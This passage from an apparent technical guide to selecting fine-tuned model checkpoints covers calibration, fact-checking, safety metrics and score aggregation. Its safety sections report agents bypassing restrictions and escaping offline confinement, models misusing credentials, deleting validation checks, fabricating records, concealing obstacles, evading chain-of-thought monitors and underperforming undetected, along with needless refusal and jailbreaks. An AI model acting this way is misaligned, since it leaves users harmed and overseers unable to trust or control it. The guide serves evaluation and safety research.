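To measure calibration, evaluators sort answers into groups by confidence and compare each group's average confidence with its accuracy. Expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap, weighted by group size:

ECE = Σ (n_m / N) · | accuracy_m − confidence_m |

Here n_m is the number of answers in group m, and N is the total. If half the answers have 95 percent confidence and 80 percent accuracy, and the other half have 60 percent confidence and 55 percent accuracy, ECE is 10 percentage points.

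In *The Alignment Paradox*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) used 22,267 factual questions to test the models released after each training stage of Tülu 3, an open model built on Llama 3.1. They called an answer confident if the model assigned its words an average probability of at least 95 percent.

| Stage | Confident and right | Confident and wrong | Share of confident answers that were right |
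|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 6.49% | 0.28% | 96% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 13.25% | 1.16% | 92% |
| DPO | 21.29% | 2.79% | 88% |
| Reinforcement learning on checkable answers | 24.62% | 3.83% | 87% |

Confident errors rose from 63 to 852, which the team describes as a 13.7-fold increase. That exaggerates the decline in accuracy, because confident correct answers also nearly quadrupled. The last column, calculated from the other two, shows a smaller but real decline. By the final stage, 95 percent confidence corresponded to about 87 percent accuracy.

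The team attributes this to DPO, which keeps rewarding a wider gap between the preferred and rejected responses, however wide the gap already is. Limiting the gap reduced confident errors by up to 35.3 percent compared with ordinary DPO. However, the study needs independent confirmation because its tables are inconsistent about whether instruction tuning raised or lowered accuracy. It also compares training stages, so it can't show when calibration begins to decline within a single run.

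Asking a model the same question several times may not expose factual errors. In the base models, disagreement between repeated answers separated wrong answers from right ones fairly well, with a score of 0.78, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The score fell to 0.51 in the instruction-tuned models, which often repeated the same false answer.

### How reliable are automatic fact-checkers?

A team with 20 checkpoints and 250 test prompts has 5,000 long responses to check. Human checking, at an estimated $4 per response, would cost $20,000. The original VeriScore software takes about two minutes per response, or a week in total, while the faster version by Chen, Kulikov and colleagues would take about seven hours on a large cluster. Most teams will therefore use software, but its errors can distort the ranking. If a later checkpoint's false claims are more convincing, the software may accept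 more of them and rank that checkpoint above a more accurate one. Li's judges could similarly mistake a decline for an upgrade.

Checkers also differ in how they treat claims they find no evidence for. VeriScore counts them as unsupported, which penalizes true but obscure statements. The reward used by Chen, Asai and colleagues penalized only contradictions, so a made-up claim about someone the retrieved pages never mention could go unpenalized. The researchers also dropped training prompts with fewer than three retrieved documents, which leaves out the obscure topics where made-up claims are hardest to catch.

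There is little evidence on how often checkers agree with people. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues did no human validation because of the cost. They used different models to check facts in training and in the final test, which makes it less likely that the policy had just learned one checker's quirks. Janiak and colleagues tested their judge's factuality decisions against annotators, but the judge compared whole responses with reference answers, so its agreement rate may not apply to checking separate claims.

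In the same study, PPO, DPO and KTO models were about equally factual on prompts like those used in training, but the DPO and KTO models were more factual than the PPO models on unfamiliar prompts. A selection set drawn only from familiar prompts could fail to show such a difference.

Software can eliminate some checkpoints, but people should check a random sample of claims from each remaining checkpoint before the final choice. The sample should include claims that the software accepted, because persuasive falsehoods are most likely to be among them. The people checking should have sources and enough time, and shouldn't know which checkpoint produced which claim.

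## Safety

A response can be accurate and still do harm. Correct instructions for making a poison would pass a factual test, and the person who asked for them would probably prefer them to a refusal. Neither of those tests can stand in for a test of safety, which covers several different failures:

| Measure | Test | What counts as a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful compliance | Requests the model shouldn't fulfill | The response gives help that the developer's policy forbids |
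| Needless refusal | Harmless requests, including some that sound dangerous | The response refuses |
| Rule violations under adversarial questioning | People or software try to make the model break a rule | The model breaks it |
| Acting outside permission | Tasks in which a restriction stands in the way of finishing | The model ignores or gets around the restriction |
| Misreporting work | Tasks the model can't fully complete | The model's report hides or misstates what happened |

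OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), on the company's flagship model of September 2026, reports the share of responses and actions that OpenAI's policies allow, so a higher score means less harmful compliance. The test conversations are hard cases that earlier models handled badly, so the failure rates don't show how often ordinary users see disallowed responses. OpenAI runs these tests without the filters it uses in production. A team comparing checkpoints should do the same, because filters could hide differences between them.

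The last two measures apply to agents, which are models that use tools to carry out tasks. OpenAI's late 2026 post *How we measure alignment* describes tests of whether agents bypass explicit denials, attack systems outside their task, expose sensitive data or carry out unauthorized requests from other agents. Other tests check whether models conceal the obstacles that kept them from finishing. Evaluators have to examine an agent's actions as well as its messages, since an agent can delete the wrong files and omit this from its summary.

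No list of measures is complete, and OpenAI had no test for sycophancy when it launched the GPT-4o update.

### Harmful compliance and needless refusal

*Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements* (Glaese, McAleese et al., 2022) points out that an agent that answers every question with "I can't answer that" is perfectly harmless but not very useful. Choosing a checkpoint by harmful compliance alone therefore favors the one that refuses most often, while using only needless refusal favors one that complies with every request, including harmful ones.

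Training can also shift the point at which a model starts to refuse without making it any better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones. One rate then improves and the other gets worse. Consider three invented checkpoints:

| Checkpoint | Harmful compliance | Needless refusal |
|---|---|---|
| A | 8% | 5% |
| B | 3% | 15% |
| C | 4% | 5% |

C is better than A because it complies with half as many harmful requests and refuses no more harmless ones. The choice between B and C depends on what people ask. Suppose people make 100,000 requests on sensitive topics, and 1 in 100 is harmful. B would give 30 harmful responses and C would give 40, but B would refuse 9,900 more harmless requests. That might be worthwhile if the harmful requests concerned biological weapons, but not if they concerned insulting jokes.

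For this reason, OpenAI plots the two rates on one chart, and it reports that GPT-6 Astra did better on both than GPT-5.6 and GPT-5.5. OpenAI also looks for unnecessary or judgmental caveats, which a count of refusals would miss.

### Sparrow

Sparrow, a DeepMind dialogue agent described by Glaese and colleagues in 2022, is an early example of measuring safety separately. It was built on a language model with 70 billion parameters and could search the web for evidence. Glaese and colleagues trained separate models for preference and for rule violations, whereas Bai and colleagues had trained one reward model on all their human feedback, for both helpfulness and harmlessness.

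Sparrow's developers wrote 23 short rules for it, such as "Do not make statements which are threatening." They trained a preference model on raters' choices of the best of several responses. They trained a separate rule model on conversations in which each participant received one rule, tried to get Sparrow to break it, and then judged whether it had. The rule model learned to estimate the probability that a dialogue broke a given rule.

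During reinforcement learning, the team averaged the rule scores and added the result to the preference score. The two scores had different ranges, so the team first rescaled each by its own running mean and standard deviation. They also added automatic rewards for valid and concise responses.

The team joined the scores differently when Sparrow answered a user. It wrote eight candidate responses and returned the one with the highest value of

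score = σ(r − r̄) · (q₁ · q₂ · … · qₙ)^(1/n)

Here r is the preference score, r̄ is the average preference score on validation data, and qᵢ is the probability that the response follows rule i. The second factor is a geometric mean, so one low value lowers it more than it would lower an ordinary average.

With 23 rules, though, one low value has only a modest effect. Suppose a response has a 99 percent chance of following each of 22 rules but only a 10 percent chance of following the last. The second factor is then about 0.90, compared with 0.99 for a response that is safe on every rule. A safe response of average appeal scores 0.5 × 0.99, or 0.495. The unsafe response scores higher if its preference score is more than about 0.21 above average, which corresponds to about 55 percent of raters preferring it. A slight gain in appeal can therefore outweigh a 90 percent chance of breaking a rule,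 which a threshold rule would not allow.

The version that combined reinforcement learning with choosing among eight candidate responses did best on both measures. It broke the targeted rule in 8 percent of the conversations in which people tried to make it do so. In comparisons with two models guided only by a written prompt, raters preferred its responses more often than they preferred any other version's.

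The team also trained policies with parts of the method removed. Training on preference alone made responses much more popular with raters but increased rule violations, so the win rate alone would have shown only the improvement. Adding the rule reward and adding adversarial conversations to the training data each reduced violations. Using both gave the lowest violation rate, and raters still clearly preferred the result to the untrained model.

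Sparrow's training did not help with the rules against stereotypes, medical advice, legal advice, microaggressions and insults, but the overall violation rate hid this. The team had collected less data on these rules, partly to protect raters' well-being. They also suspected that web searches turned up convincing support for bad answers, and that many preference raters had never seen the rules. An average over rules can hide a serious decline on one of them. If evaluators test Sparrow's 18 rules equally often, a rise in violations of one rule from 2 to 20 percent adds only one percentage point to the overall rate.

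Sparrow's 8 percent violation rate also depends on how hard people tried to make it break a rule and how they judged the result, and raters sometimes disagreed about whether it had broken one. A violation rate is therefore most useful for comparing checkpoints that the same people have questioned in the same way. When comparing models, Sparrow's team rotated them among raters.

### How many tests a rare failure takes

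Serious failures are often rare, and a clean result on a small test is weak evidence. If a checkpoint's true failure rate is p, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. The upper 95 percent limit is the value of p that makes this chance 5 percent:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

If a checkpoint has no failures in 300 trials, the 95 percent upper confidence limit on its failure rate is about 1 percent. Showing at the same confidence level that the rate is below 0.1 percent takes about 3,000 trials without a failure, and below 0.01 percent takes about 30,000.

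Comparing two checkpoints takes still more. For true failure rates p₁ and p₂, the number of prompts each checkpoint needs is roughly

n = (z₁ + z₂)² · [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The values of z are the same as in the formula for win rates, again for 80 percent power.

| True failure rates | Prompts per checkpoint |
|---|---|
| 10% and 14% | 1,030 |
| 1% and 2% | 2,300 |
| 1% and 1.4% | 11,600 |
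| 0.1% and 0.14% | 118,000 |

In three of these rows, the worse checkpoint fails 40 percent more often than the better one, but the number of prompts needed grows more than a hundredfold as failures become rarer. This is a good reason to use difficult or adversarial prompts. If such prompts raise the failure rates from about 1 percent to about 10 percent, a team needs about a tenth as many. The team then has to assume that the checkpoint that fails more on hard prompts also fails more in ordinary use.

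Running both checkpoints on the same prompts reduces the number of prompts needed to compare them if they tend to fail on the same ones. Suppose both fail on 0.8 percent of prompts, only the better checkpoint fails on another 0.2 percent, and only the worse one fails on another 0.6 percent. The failure rates are again 1.0 and 1.4 percent, but about 3,900 prompts are enough, because prompts on which both fail no longer add noise to the comparison.

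Success rates close to 100 percent are easier to compare as failure rates. According to Business Today's *An AI model that can hack?*, OpenAI's security model GPT-6 Cyber stayed within its limits 99.93 percent of the time on the ExploitGym Honeypot test, up from 94.49 percent for GPT-5.6 Cyber. The failure rate thus fell from 5.51 to 0.07 percent, a factor of about 79. In 300 trials, the older model would fail about 17 times, and the newer one would have an 81 percent chance of not failing at all.

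Small failure rates matter more when an attacker can keep trying. One of OpenAI's tests uses jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's training to refuse. The model passes only if it gives no unsafe help in any of n attempts. If each attempt independently has a 1 percent chance of success, a model withstands 100 attempts about 37 percent of the time, compared with 24 percent if the chance is 1.4 percent.

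When harmful responses are rare, the grading software's false alarms can also outnumber the harmful responses it catches. Suppose 1 percent of responses are harmful, and the software flags 90 percent of them along with 1 percent of the harmless ones. Out of 10,000 responses, it flags 90 harmful ones and 99 harmless ones. People should therefore read every flagged response, which is practical with only 189. They should also read a sample of the rest, because the software missed 10 harmful responses.

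None of these calculations covers situations that the test leaves out. Even 300 different attacks give little information about one that nobody has thought of. OpenAI added a similar warning to its system card six days after publication, saying that the absence of observed failures "does not establish reliability across settings." Half the prompts in OpenAI's fixed jailbreak tests come from an attacking model that it kept out of training, which gives some evidence about unfamiliar attacks.

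### Misalignment flags during training

Monitoring during training can supplement safety tests on saved checkpoints. During reinforcement learning, OpenAI tracks misalignment flags, which mark signs that the model is acting against what its developers or users intend. In its post on measuring alignment, OpenAI says it uses these flags to investigate how training contributes to bad behavior and to help decide whether to continue, modify or pause a run.

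Such a record could also help with choosing a checkpoint. If flags for concealed failures became common after step 400, the checkpoints before that step would be worth examining more closely. But tasks can vary between steps, so a sudden rise may come from a batch with more opportunities to misbehave. Running the checkpoints from before and after the rise on one fixed set of tasks would show whether the model or the tasks caused it.

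A fall in flags is harder to interpret. Leaving false alarms aside,

flagged share = true rate × share of misbehavior the monitor detects

Suppose misbehavior rises from 0.5 to 1 percent of responses during a run, while the monitor's detection rate falls from 80 to 30 percent. The share of responses that the monitor correctly flags then falls from 0.4 to 0.3 percent, so the model seems to be getting safer even though it misbehaves twice as often.

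OpenAI has some evidence that detection can get harder. Some of its monitors read a reasoning model's chain of thought, the written working the model produces. The GPT-6 Astra system card reports that the model had more control over its chain of thought than GPT-5.6 Sol and was less likely to put incriminating information there. When testers pushed it to evade monitoring, it could deliberately underperform on evaluations without being detected. These results come mostly from tests in which OpenAI told the model to evade its monitors, so they show that it can do this but not that it tends to. They also compare released models, so they don't show how much detection changes within one training run.

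A single flagged event can be enough to stop a run. On September 20, 2026, an agent in training got around a restriction meant to keep it offline and reached a public chatbot. The monitoring system alerted OpenAI after 15 minutes, and the company stopped the run about two and a half hours later, according to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*.

After training, OpenAI also runs an alignment evaluation that can block a model even from internal use (*Safety overview*, 2026). The company introduced this evaluation with GPT-6 Astra. Once a model passes, researchers' own work with it provides more evidence, though their tasks may not resemble those of outside users.

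OpenAI gives auditor agents a large amount of computing power to search for failures that are too rare or dangerous to wait for in ordinary use. The auditors change a task or its setting, observe the model's response, and adjust their next attempt. They have found models using other people's credentials, removing validation checks that blocked progress, and inventing replacement records without telling the user. OpenAI confirms such findings and turns them into fixed tests when its existing tests have missed the problem.

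An auditor keeps searching where it expects trouble, so its findings don't measure how often a checkpoint fails. If it finds a fault in one checkpoint after a thousand attempts, the team should test the other checkpoints in the same situation before concluding that they differ.

### When a model recognizes a test

A model may behave differently if it recognizes that it is being tested. OpenAI measures part of this awareness as "metagaming," in which a model reasons in its chain of thought about how someone will grade, reward or monitor its work. The measure doesn't include awareness that the model doesn't write down.

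In a recent study, OpenAI found that models with high metagaming rates respected warnings more often in production than in comparable tests. The tests therefore made these models look worse than they were, though one might expect models to behave better when they recognize a test. The company's experiments suggest that this is partly because of what a model thinks the test is for. For instance, a model that thinks an exercise is about finishing the task might ignore a warning that it would respect in real work.

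Models that scored better on the test still tended to do better in production. That supports using such tests to compare checkpoints, even if the measured failure rates are wrong. However, successive checkpoints are usually more alike than separate models, so a smaller measurement error can reverse their ranking. For example, an early checkpoint might ignore warnings in 2 percent of real cases and 3 percent of test cases, and a later one in 1.5 percent of real cases and 3.5 percent of test cases. The later checkpoint is safer, but the earlier one scores better on the test.

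Awareness of being tested, like a judge's bias, distorts the ranking only if its effect differs between checkpoints, so teams should record how often each checkpoint mentions being tested, along with its test scores. If two checkpoints differ much in this rate, a small difference in their safety scores is weak evidence that one is safer.

Tests built from real conversations contain fewer signs that they are tests. Before releasing GPT-5.4 Thinking, OpenAI took users' conversations with an earlier model, removed identifying details, had the new model write its own final response, and labeled the results with software. The same method allows a fair comparison of several checkpoints, because each continues the same conversations from the same point.

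Agents are harder to test this way because their next step depends on what their tools return. OpenAI has another language model imitate the tools, using recorded tool responses and a copy of the files. Inconsistencies in the imitation can still reveal to the agent that it is being tested. In one such simulation, with more than 54,000 internal programming tasks, GPT-6 Astra received roughly half as many flags for more serious misbehavior as GPT-5.6 Sol. That many tasks were probably necessary. If the older model's flag rate had been 0.1 percent, detecting a drop by half would have taken about 47,000 tasks per model.

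Developers can also build tests from past failures. In an account of incidents with a long-running model, OpenAI reports that it paused the model's internal use and built adversarial tests from those incidents. Improving the model's scores on the tests led to safer behavior in production. This link between scores and behavior in real use is better evidence for a test than how realistic it looks.

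### The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra

In September 2026, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October, because of its results on alignment tests. Rai (2026) reports in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* that the model showed more deceptive behavior than its predecessor. In some tests, it didn't accurately disclose what it had done, and it tended to go beyond what users had authorized without checking with them. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that it "didn't quite meet the bar" in both areas.

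The same model had become less prone to what OpenAI calls "model laziness," or stopping before a task is complete, according to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch after safety tests*. Jain said it was difficult to keep an agent within its permissions while still letting it push through obstacles. This resembles the trade-off between harmful compliance and needless refusal. An agent that never gives up will eventually push through a restriction that someone set on purpose, but one that gives up at every obstacle would pass any test for unauthorized actions. Such a test therefore needs a companion test in which the agent has permission to continue and should do so.

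OpenAI said it would investigate the cause of the regression and keep refining the underlying model. The press accounts describe the kinds of failure that counted against the model but give no rates, so they don't show how far it fell short.

Tests of similar behavior can also give conflicting results about which model is safer. OpenAI's own evaluations found that GPT-6 Astra stayed within its authorized scope better than GPT-5.6 Sol. However, Mint reports that the UK's AI Security Institute found GPT-6 Astra more likely to carry out unauthorized attacks on software suppliers in simulation. One possible reason is that a more capable model completes attacks that a weaker one would attempt but fail to complete. Counting attempts as well as completed attacks would show whether a later checkpoint tries to break limits more often or only succeeds more often when it tries.

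### Regressions in GPT-6.2

OpenAI next released GPT-6.2 Astra and a smaller model, GPT-6.2 Sol, despite some regressions. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (November 17, 2026), quoted on the blog thezvi, reports that both models performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment evaluations, particularly those of agentic tasks. However, they were more likely to omit known obstacles when reporting on their work. GPT-6.2 Astra also showed more signs of recognizing evaluations, and in some tests it was better at evading monitors that read its chain of thought.

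Capability scores would not have revealed any of this. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 5.2 points higher than GPT-6 Astra on a test of professional work and 9 points higher on a test of scientific work, each at less than a third of the cost.

The blog's author argues that unchanged alignment scores mean OpenAI is losing ground, because he expects evaluations to become more misleading and the challenge to grow. His first reason is less certain than it sounds, because the scores may understate a more test-aware model's safety if it behaves better in production than in tests, as OpenAI found with warnings. Measurements from real use are needed to tell whether the GPT-6.2 scores overstate or understate the model's safety.

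OpenAI also found that both models had become less resistant to jailbreaks, so it adjusted the threshold at which they refuse high-risk requests. A stricter threshold can reduce harmful compliance but increase needless refusals. A team that repairs a checkpoint this way should therefore treat the result as a new candidate and repeat the tests that the original checkpoint passed, including those on harmless requests.

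## Combining several measures into one choice

After testing preference, repetition, factual accuracy and safety, a team has several scores for each checkpoint but can keep only one checkpoint. The scores often disagree, as in these invented results:

| Checkpoint | Win rate | Repetitive responses | Factual precision | Unsafe responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 55% | 1% | 80% | 1.0% |
| B | 61% | 2% | 78% | 1.2% |
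| C | 63% | 6% | 71% | 1.4% |
| D | 54% | 15% | 64% | 2.6% |

D has the highest reward, C has the highest win rate, and A has the best score on each of the other three measures. The choice depends on how much of one good the team would give up for another, and each common rule makes a different assumption about that:

| Rule | How it trades one measure for another | Choice |
|---|---|---|
| Pareto front with human judgment | People decide case by case | Probably B |
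| Thresholds, then ranking | Nothing makes up for a failed limit; once all limits are met, only the ranking measure counts | B |
| Strict order of priority | Never; lower measures only break ties | A if safety comes first, C if win rate does |
| Weighted sum | At a fixed rate, however good or bad the scores are | B with equal weights, C with most of the weight on win rate |
| Sum of ranks | One place in any ranking is worth one place in any other | A |

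### How the rules work

A beats D on every measure, so D is off the Pareto front and the team can drop it without deciding which measure matters most. A, B and C are all on the front. Moving from A to B gains 6 points of win rate and loses 2 points of precision, while moving from B to C gains only 2 points of win rate and loses 7 of precision. Most people would probably choose B. But people may disagree, and someone with a favorite can find reasons for it afterwards. More checkpoints also end up on the front as measures are added. With 20 checkpoints and four unrelated measures, about 11 would be on the front on average, compared with three or four for two measures.

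A threshold rule needs less discussion once the limits are set. Suppose the team allows at most 3 percent repetitive responses and 1.5 percent unsafe ones, and requires at least 75 percent precision. Checkpoints A and B pass, and B wins because it has the higher win rate. The rule's weakness is that it rejects a checkpoint that barely misses a limit, such as one with 74.9 percent precision, even if people love its answers. The limits can also decide the winner, so a team should set them before it sees the scores. For example, relaxing them to 6 percent repetition and 71 percent precision would let C in, and C would win.

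*Less Sycophancy, Stronger Refusal?* (2026) used this kind of rule to choose among models trained to be more or less sycophantic. Candidates had to pass a quality test and stay within an anomaly limit of 4.5 percent, and the team ranked those that did by their sycophancy on 203 held-out prompts. Refusals were the subject of the study, so leaving them out of the ranking kept the selection from favoring a particular result.

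Under a strict order of priority, the second measure matters only when checkpoints tie on the first. *Shapley-based Data Valuation for LLM Alignment via Sequential Preference Optimization* (2025) ranks checkpoints by the share of validation examples on which training made the preferred response more likely relative to the rejected one. It breaks ties by the improvement in preference accuracy, then by the average margin.

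Exact ties are rare when measures are precise, so the first measure usually determines the choice by itself. In the example, a team that puts safety first would choose A because its unsafe rate is 0.2 points lower than B's. The team would need more than 40,000 prompts per checkpoint to detect that difference reliably, according to the formula for comparing failure rates. A sensible fix is to count small differences as ties. If the team treats unsafe rates within 0.3 points of the best as equal, A and B tie on safety, and the team chooses B for its higher win rate.

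A weighted sum requires a common scale. One way is to rescale each measure so that the worst candidate gets 0 and the best gets 1:

rescaled score = (score − worst) / (best − worst)

| Checkpoint | Win rate | Repetition | Precision | Safety | Total, equal weights | Total, 0.7 on win rate and 0.1 on each other measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.11 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.78 | 0.38 |
| B | 0.78 | 0.93 | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.86 | 0.81 |
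| C | 1.00 | 0.64 | 0.44 | 0.75 | 0.71 | 0.88 |
| D | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

A weighted sum lets a good score make up for any fault, which is a poor assumption when the fault is serious. *Pareto Optimization or Cascaded Weighted Sum* (2022) describes a compromise that multiplies the total by a factor between 0 and 1 for each broken limit. With a factor of 0.8, C's total would fall from 0.88 to 0.57 because C breaks two limits, and B would win even with most of the weight on win rate.

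Adding up each checkpoint's ranks avoids the need to put the measures on a common scale. A is third on win rate and first on everything else, for a total of 6. B is second on everything, for a total of 8, and C's total is 10. The lowest total wins, so the rule selects A. But ranks discard the size of each difference, as *Partial Rankings of Optimizers* (2024) points out. B's lead of 6 points over A in win rate counts the same as A's lead of 0.2 points over B in safety.

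### What a weighted sum can never choose

With positive weights, a weighted sum always selects a checkpoint on the Pareto front. However, some checkpoints on the front can't win with any weights. Suppose B had a win rate of 58 percent and a precision of 75 percent, and consider only those two measures. B would still be on the front, with a better win rate than A and better precision than C. Let w be the weight on win rate and 1 − w the weight on precision. Then

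B beats A if 58w + 75(1 − w) > 55w + 80(1 − w), so w > 0.625

B beats C if 58w + 75(1 − w) > 63w + 71(1 − w), so w < 0.444

No weight satisfies both conditions. On a graph of precision against win rate, the straight line from A to C has a precision of 76.6 at B's win rate, and B's precision is lower. Changing the weights only tilts the line along which checkpoints score equally, so either A or C always scores higher than B. Rescaling the measures doesn't help because it only changes the weights.

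*ParetoChat* (2026) notes that a weighted sum may miss some Pareto-optimal points, which it calls "unsupported", when the options are discrete, as checkpoints are. *Multicriteria Optimization and Decision Making* (2024), a textbook, warns that weighted sums tend to favor extreme solutions and are therefore risky when the shape of the Pareto front is unknown.

Rejecting B is correct if a point of precision is worth the same number of points of win rate at every level, because A or C is then better than B. The rule fails when a team cares about balance. For example, if a team wants a win rate of at least 57 percent and a precision of at least 74 percent, only B qualifies.

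### How a bad checkpoint can change the winner

Removing D from the original example changes the winner, though it shouldn't, since nobody would choose D. When the team rescales the scores of the remaining three, the equal-weight totals become 0.75 for A, 0.71 for B and 0.25 for C, so A now wins.

D's poor scores had stretched the scales. With D present, unsafe rates ran from 1.0 to 2.6 percent, so the gap between A and B looked small. Without D they run from 1.0 to 1.4 percent, and the same gap covers half the scale. Equal weights therefore imply very different exchange rates:

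| One percentage point of | Worth in win rate, with D | Worth in win rate, without D |
|---|---|---|
| Repetition | 0.64 points | 1.6 points |
| Factual precision | 0.56 points | 0.89 points |
| Unsafe responses | 5.6 points | 20 points |

A team can thus change its safety policy without noticing by saving one more late checkpoint or dropping a broken one. Dividing each score by its standard deviation among the candidates causes the same problem.

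Sums of ranks have the same problem. Suppose we add three checkpoints to the original four, with win rates of 57, 58 and 59 percent, all worse than B on every measure. They push A from third to sixth on win rate but don't change A's or B's other ranks. A's total rises from 6 to 9, so B wins with 8. Arrow's impossibility theorem implies that with three or more candidates, any method of merging rankings must sometimes violate at least one of a few reasonable requirements, such as that the order of two candidates shouldn't depend on a third.

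Fixing the ends of each scale in advance keeps a checkpoint's weighted sum from depending on which other checkpoints are compared. The team might score win rate from 50 to 70 percent, repetition from 10 percent down to 0, precision from 60 to 90 percent and unsafe responses from 3 percent down to 0. Equal weights then give B 0.64, A 0.62 and C 0.49, whether or not D is included. But choosing the scales also sets the relative weights of the measures. With these scales, a one-point drop in unsafe responses counts as much as a gain of about 6.7 points (20/3) in win rate. The team should calculate these trade-offs and check that it agrees with them.

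In 2025, HELM, a set of public leaderboards for language models, began ranking models by their average score across tests, with each test scored on a fixed scale from 0 to 1. Earlier versions used the average share of other models that a model beat on each test, which amounts to a sum of ranks. Xu, Mai and Liang (2025) explain in *HELM Capabilities* that the old ranking depended on which models were compared, and that small changes in test scores could reverse the order. However, tests with more widely varying scores have more influence on the new ranking. Gemini 2.0 Flash came first with 0.679, ahead of Claude 3.7 Sonnet with 0.674, mainly because of its mathematics score, although other models led on the other four tests.

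### A rule for near-ties

Measurement error can help to decide how much of one measure to give up for another. Matrenok, Moalla and Gulcehre (2025), in *Quantile Reward Policy Optimization*, used it this way when they compared a new training method with DPO and two other methods. For each method, starting model and chat dataset, they tried six ways of preparing the training data and nine combinations of settings, and saved five checkpoints per run. That gave 270 candidates, from which they chose one:

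1. For each way of preparing the data, they kept the checkpoint with the highest average reward on validation prompts.
2. Of those six, they kept the ones within a one-sided 98 percent confidence bound of the best reward.
3. Of those, they kept the ones within a one-sided 80 percent bound of the best length-controlled reward.
4. If several remained, they took the one with the highest reward.

The length-controlled reward is

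R_LC = R − k · σ_R · (L − μ_L) / σ_L

Here R is the reward and L is the length of the response. The average length μ_L and the standard deviations of length and reward, σ_L and σ_R, are calculated from the starting model's responses to the same prompt. The slope k measures how strongly reward rises with length in the trained model's responses. If k is 0.2, a response one standard deviation longer than average loses 0.2 standard deviations of reward.

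The two confidence levels make the reward test lenient and the length test strict. Under a normal distribution, a 98 percent bound extends about 2.05 standard errors below the best score, and an 80 percent bound about 0.84. If the best reward is 0.200 and the standard error is 0.001, any finalist with a reward of at least 0.198 stays in, and the choice then depends mostly on the length-controlled reward.

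This is a strict order of priority that counts near-ties as ties. It needs no weights, and it doesn't reject a checkpoint over a difference that may be luck. But how easily a difference can be measured doesn't determine how much it matters. Sampling more responses also narrows the bounds, which moves the choice closer to one based on reward alone. Matrenok and colleagues evaluated each checkpoint three times, which gives only a rough estimate of the error.

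Both rewards also came from the same reward model, so the rule can't detect faults, other than length, that the model doesn't penalize. In one experiment, SimPO, a rival method, had a higher reward than the new method (0.1539 against 0.1504) but a lower length-controlled reward (0.1535 against 0.1556). On AlpacaEval 2, a separate test that compares answers with GPT-4 Turbo's, the new method had the higher length-controlled win rate, 49.8 percent against 47.0. This offers the rule some outside support, but both measures that favored the new method correct for length, so they aren't fully independent.

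The team has at least made its rule public. They report that several papers in the field don't document how the settings were chosen, which makes their results hard to reproduce.

### Where weights can come from

A team that uses a weighted sum must choose the weights. Equal weights are a common convention, but there is no particular reason to think they are right.

A developer's stated policy sometimes determines how to combine the measures, but policies rarely contain numbers. A statement that safety comes before helpfulness describes an order of priority, and a ban on certain kinds of help is closer to a limit. A team that turns such a policy into a weight of, say, 0.4 has chosen that number itself.

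Weights can also come from the cost of each error. Suppose each response contains 10 claims. In 1,000 responses, B would then produce 60 more winning answers than A, but also 10 more repetitive responses, 200 more unsupported claims and 2 more unsafe responses. If a repetitive response cancels one win, an unsupported claim cancels a tenth of a win, and an unsafe response cancels u wins, B is better when

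60 − 10 − 20 − 2u > 0, so u < 15

The team can set the weights by asking concrete questions, such as whether an unsafe response is more than 15 times as bad as a win is good. The answer depends on how much harm the response could do. A separate penalty for repetition can count the same error twice, because raters who dislike repetition have already marked repetitive responses down. The team should add a penalty only for harm that raters miss.

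The third source is regression on human judgments. People compare pairs of responses, and software finds the weights that best predict their choices:

P(i beats j) = σ( w₁(m₁ᵢ − m₁ⱼ) + w₂(m₂ᵢ − m₂ⱼ) + … )

Here m₁ᵢ is response i's score on the first measure, w₁ is that measure's weight, and so on. Fitting the weights on individual responses makes sense because a handful of checkpoints provides too few data points.

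In *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts*, Wang, Xiong and colleagues (2024) went further and let the weights depend on the prompt. Their reward model, ArmoRM, scores each response on 19 qualities, including helpfulness, correctness and verbosity. A small network trained on pairwise preferences sets the weights for each prompt. They argue that fixed weights are too rigid, because safety should count heavily when a prompt could easily lead to a harmful answer and hardly at all when someone asks for help with mathematics. When a team uses such a model to choose checkpoints, the mix of prompts in the selection set affects how much safety counts.

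Most of the 19 scores rose with verbosity, so any positive weights would have rewarded long answers. Wang and colleagues subtracted a multiple of the verbosity score from each of the others, choosing the multiple so that the adjusted score no longer correlated with verbosity on a reference dataset. Matrenok's team used ArmoRM as their reward model and found that it still gave longer answers higher scores in conversations unlike the reference data, so they added the length-controlled reward.

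A more basic problem with regression is that it may give factual precision a weight near zero, because raters often miss false claims. It is therefore suitable only for qualities raters can see, such as tone and clarity, unless they have time to check sources.

### Which cheap measures predict human preference

A team can combine its measures well and still choose badly if the measures don't predict what matters. In *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, Frick, Li and colleagues (2024) scored reward models in many ways before training policies with them, then checked which scores had predicted people's preferences among the policies. They published the tests as Preference Proxy Evaluations (PPE).

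The scores before training came from two datasets. One contains 16,038 votes by Chatbot Arena users on pairs of answers from 20 models. The other contains 2,555 prompts, such as mathematics and programming problems, whose answers software can check, with 32 responses to each prompt. The team computed 12 metrics across 12 domains.

They then chose nine well-known reward models and used each to train a copy of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. All nine reward models scored the same 16 responses to each of 8,000 prompts. For each prompt, the preferred response was the reward model's favorite and the rejected one came from a random lower place in its ranking. DPO then trained a policy on each set of pairs. Only the reward model differed, so any real difference between the policies came from it. Over six days in September 2024, Chatbot Arena users cast 12,190 votes between these policies and a few unmodified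 Llama models:

| Reward model used in training | Arena score |
|---|---|
| Athene-RM-70B | 1216 |
| Athene-RM-8B | 1209 |
| InternLM2-7B-Reward | 1204 |
| Llama-3-OffsetBias-RM-8B | 1200 |
| ArmoRM-Llama3-8B | 1189 |
| None (starting model) | 1178 |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 1176 |
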